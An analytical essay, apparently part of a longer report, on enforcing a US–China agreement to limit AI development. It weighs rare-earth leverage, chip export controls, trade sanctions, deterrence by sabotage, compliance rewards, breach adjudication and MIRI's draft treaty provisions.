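China can respond to a threat to restrict its AI by threatening to stop exporting rare earths, a tactic it has used successfully in other disputes. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for several of these metals. The next month, Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run short of rare-earth magnets. China announced much broader restrictions that October, then suspended them for a year as part of a truce. In return, the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

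Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that China is now confident it knows how to intimidate Trump. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that America loosened its chip controls that December for fear of further disruption to trade. If Beijing thinks Washington would back down again, *t* may be too low for Salib's plan to work.

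The November rule is some evidence against this, because Washington restricted China's use of rented chips and Xi still met Trump that week. But China may still retaliate, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the threats to the truce. China's rare-earth leverage should also shrink as other countries build mines and refineries, which will take years.

#### China's chip industry

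The threat also weakens as China makes more of its own chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies under two American policies.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
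| Enforce strict controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls more than triple the American advantage in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly, but make much less difference if it grows quickly. Whether Beijing would take the threat of such controls seriously therefore depends heavily on how fast it expects its own production to grow.

Those factories still depend on foreign machines. According to ChinaTalk's discussion of lithography, China imported about 90 immersion lithography systems a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of the number the Dutch company ASML exported. At that rate, China could approach the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of these machines. ChinaTalk suggests that a gradual restriction would be less likely to provoke another rare-earth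 crisis. A gradual restriction would also keep the threat of cutting off chip supplies useful for longer, but it would take effect far too slowly to counter a breach found a few months before breakout.

Salib's threat is therefore probably strongest in the next few years. It also seems better suited to bringing China into an agreement than to punishing it for breaking one.

### Whether chip controls create leverage

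Supporters of tighter controls think China will make concessions on AI only under pressure. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure from export controls can change Beijing's calculations. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says Washington should reject any deal that gives China chips in return for AI safety promises. It recommends talks about extreme risks instead, noting that the Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for them. Its objection to a chip deal applies more strongly to vague promises than to a limit on computing that inspectors could check.

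Critics reply that export controls give China a reason to stop relying on American chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* concludes that the October 2022 controls greatly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance, and Just Security argues that banning even weakened chips may be counterproductive for the same reason. An opinion column in the Hindustan Times, *The Jensen Huang Panic*, defends the old policy on renting because it drew Chinese business away from Chinese chipmakers and gave the United States a chance to see what was passing through the data centres.

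Both sides have some evidence. The same column cites a Reuters report that the new controls on chips and distillation slowed Chinese progress within weeks. Chinese analysts admit in private that China's AI companies would suffer greatly without American chips, according to Hindustan Times. But Beijing told companies to pause orders for chips that Washington was willing to sell, so looser controls would probably not end its drive for self-reliance. Rhodium Group likewise doubts that China would let itself remain dependent on American technology.

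Controls probably give Washington leverage now and reduce it later. But if Chinese officials expect Washington to keep the controls whatever China does, they have a reason to build factories and little reason to negotiate.

### Wider trade penalties

Washington could extend its restrictions beyond chips to Chinese exports, banks or companies in general. The threat of such sanctions probably helped reduce Chinese commercial hacking in 2015. China sells far more to the United States than it buys, so it could lose a lot, and it would lose more if Europe and Japan joined in.

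Keeping such penalties in place is much harder. In April 2025 American tariffs on most Chinese goods reached 145%, and China's on American goods reached 125%. Five weeks later both governments cut them sharply. A president might accept more economic harm to stop a dangerous AI project than to reduce a trade deficit, but voters might have to trust secret evidence. Sanctions also take months or years to have their full effect.

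Smaller penalties, written into law in advance, may therefore deter more than a threat to stop all trade. An agreement could list specific companies and products and let the other side restrict them on the day inspectors confirm a breach. A country that cheated would lose less but have more reason to expect the penalty.

### Threats of sabotage and force

The most severe response is to stop the forbidden project directly. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this threat already exists without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, they wrote, its rivals would sabotage the project, covertly at first and by open attack if necessary. Each state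 knows this and so has a reason not to seek such dominance. They called this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

If this argument is right, China doesn't have to agree to anything or keep any promise, and premises 2 and 3 are much weaker. Premise 5 would be false, since rivals could respond within breakout time. But the threat still depends on detection, and it applies only to a bid for dominance, so it would not slow the ordinary progress that Amodei wants to pace.

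In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects mainly that a rival's progress is hard to detect. A state could miss a rival's breakthrough, or attack because it mistook ordinary progress for a bid to dominate. Secret projects and sudden improvements in algorithms would make both errors more likely.

The red line is also unclear. Hendrycks and his co-authors were most concerned about AI that rapidly improves itself. David Abecassis of MIRI replied in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this trigger could come too late for a response, and that deterrence would need earlier and clearer limits. Companies already use AI to write much of their code, so Washington and Beijing could easily disagree about whether someone had crossed the line.

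Escalation is probably the most serious problem. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear weapons deter by threatening retaliation after an attack, whereas this theory requires a state to attack first, against a nuclear-armed country that may have attacked nobody. The victim might retaliate, and a leader who feared that would hesitate to strike, so rivals might doubt the threat in the crisis it was meant for.

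Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfectly clear red lines, and that governments could clarify them through talks. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends agreeing on an escalation ladder and making AI projects more transparent, possibly with inspections. These measures would make sabotage less likely to start a war, but they would require much of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to replace. The threat of sabotage may give governments a reason to negotiate limits, but it looks like a dangerous way to enforce them without an agreement.

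### Rewards for compliance

A cheat also loses any benefits that depend on keeping the agreement. If the cheat who stands to gain 60 points and lose 40 would also lose rewards worth 30, *L* rises to 70 and the required chance of an early catch falls from 60% to 46%. Withholding a reward usually hurts the enforcing countries less than imposing a sanction does, so the threat is easier to believe.

Chip access is the obvious reward to offer China for joining a slowdown. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests that Washington should aim for a fixed compute advantage instead of the largest possible one, by selling China chips pegged to the quality of the best that China can make itself. That might be a sensible export policy, but it would keep China permanently in second place, which Salib expects China to refuse. A better reward might be a US advantage that shrinks by an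 agreed amount for each year of verified compliance.

The United States could withdraw access to chips more easily after a breach if Chinese companies rented them instead of buying them. Under the first policy in Rhodium Group's estimates, the companies would rent through large American cloud providers, which could measure how much computing they used and cut them off on the day inspectors confirmed a breach. China might therefore value rented chips less than chips it owned. As a compromise, the two governments could agree to the sale of some chips in small batches, with each batch released after an inspection.

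Other rewards could include a share in medical discoveries or access to AI services that both sides agree are safe. Offering these would reduce the United States' military advantage less than offering chips would. They would also be worth less to a government whose main aim is to avoid depending on American technology.

### Who decides that a breach has happened

In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The two countries had a joint commission for such disputes, but it could only discuss them, and neither side could outvote the other. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in October 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The United States had by then made dismantling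 it a condition for a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

The response worked, but it took six years. Breakout with AI might take months, so an AI agreement would need deadlines. It could give the accused country a few days to admit inspectors or switch off the suspected data centre, and treat refusal as a breach. A country that had kept to the agreement could then clear itself quickly, though it might have to expose military secrets to do so.

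Automatic penalties would speed up the response but would sometimes punish countries that had not cheated. Suppose a country has a 5% chance of cheating in any quarter, and the monitoring system raises an alarm in 90% of quarters with a breach and 5% of quarters without one. Real breaches would then cause alarms in 4.5% of all quarters and false alarms would occur in 4.75%, so slightly more than half of alarms would be false. A single alarm should therefore lead to an inspection or a pause in rewards, and heavier penalties should wait for stronger evidence.

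The United Nations Security Council could not rule against the United States or China, because each has a veto. The Iran nuclear deal was designed so that a veto could not block the penalty. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but China and Russia said the three had no right to use it and rejected the result.

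A neutral panel of scientists could establish the technical facts. The United States and China would probably not let it impose penalties, so each would still decide for itself how to respond.

### If the United States broke the agreement

China would need its own ways to respond. It could resume development, but it would start far behind, and it could not withhold the most advanced chips because American companies and their partners control them. Its best non-military option would be to stop exporting rare earths. Chinese manufacturers also sell many components to American data centres, as Hindustan Times notes, so Beijing could directly slow the expansion of American AI by withholding them. Neither measure would stop chips that were already running.

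The United States would therefore need less time to break out than China. Beijing could reasonably ask the United States to keep more chips in sealed storage, so that both countries would need about the same time. American negotiators would struggle to defend such a concession in Congress, but without something like it, Beijing might see the agreement as enforceable only against China.

An American company might also breach the agreement without the government's approval. Washington could then show good faith by shutting down the project and admitting inspectors. If the government defended the company instead, or a new president left the agreement, China would have to rely on its trade measures or threaten something worse.

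### Third countries and MIRI's draft agreement

The United States and China could not hold back AI for long on their own, because other developers would eventually catch up. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join a coalition led by both powers. The two powers would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on countries that refused to join. Scher and colleagues believe such a coalition could also suppress any remaining projects.

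Controlling the supply of chips would be a strong way for it to do this, because so few companies can make advanced ones. The November rule shows how Washington can set conditions on data centres abroad by controlling what they buy, although the countries concerned did not agree to those conditions. If China also refused to supply chips to countries outside the agreement, those countries would have few other sources. They could still use the chips they already had, and a nuclear-armed holdout such as Russia would be much harder to coerce than a small state.

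In MIRI's draft, an Executive Council governs the agreement, initially made up of the United States and China, with other powerful states possibly joining later. A small council could act quickly against a third country, but if the United States or China broke the agreement, that country would help judge its own breach. The draft therefore supports separate American and Chinese verification, so that neither has to wait for the other to accept its evidence.

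Under the treaty text in MIRI's longer version, countries should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency. If these fail, the text permits "protective actions", which may include sabotage or military attacks on AI facilities. The parties agree not to retaliate for a proportionate action of this kind or treat it as aggression.

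MIRI's provisions put much the same threat as mutual assured AI malfunction inside a treaty. The treaty's limits on training and chips are clearer than a "bid for dominance", which should reduce the risk of attacking by mistake. But a nuclear power might not accept an attack on its own territory, even if it had signed the treaty. The provisions could probably stop a large project in a small country. Between the United States and China, the milder responses are more believable, but they would need a long breakout time to work.
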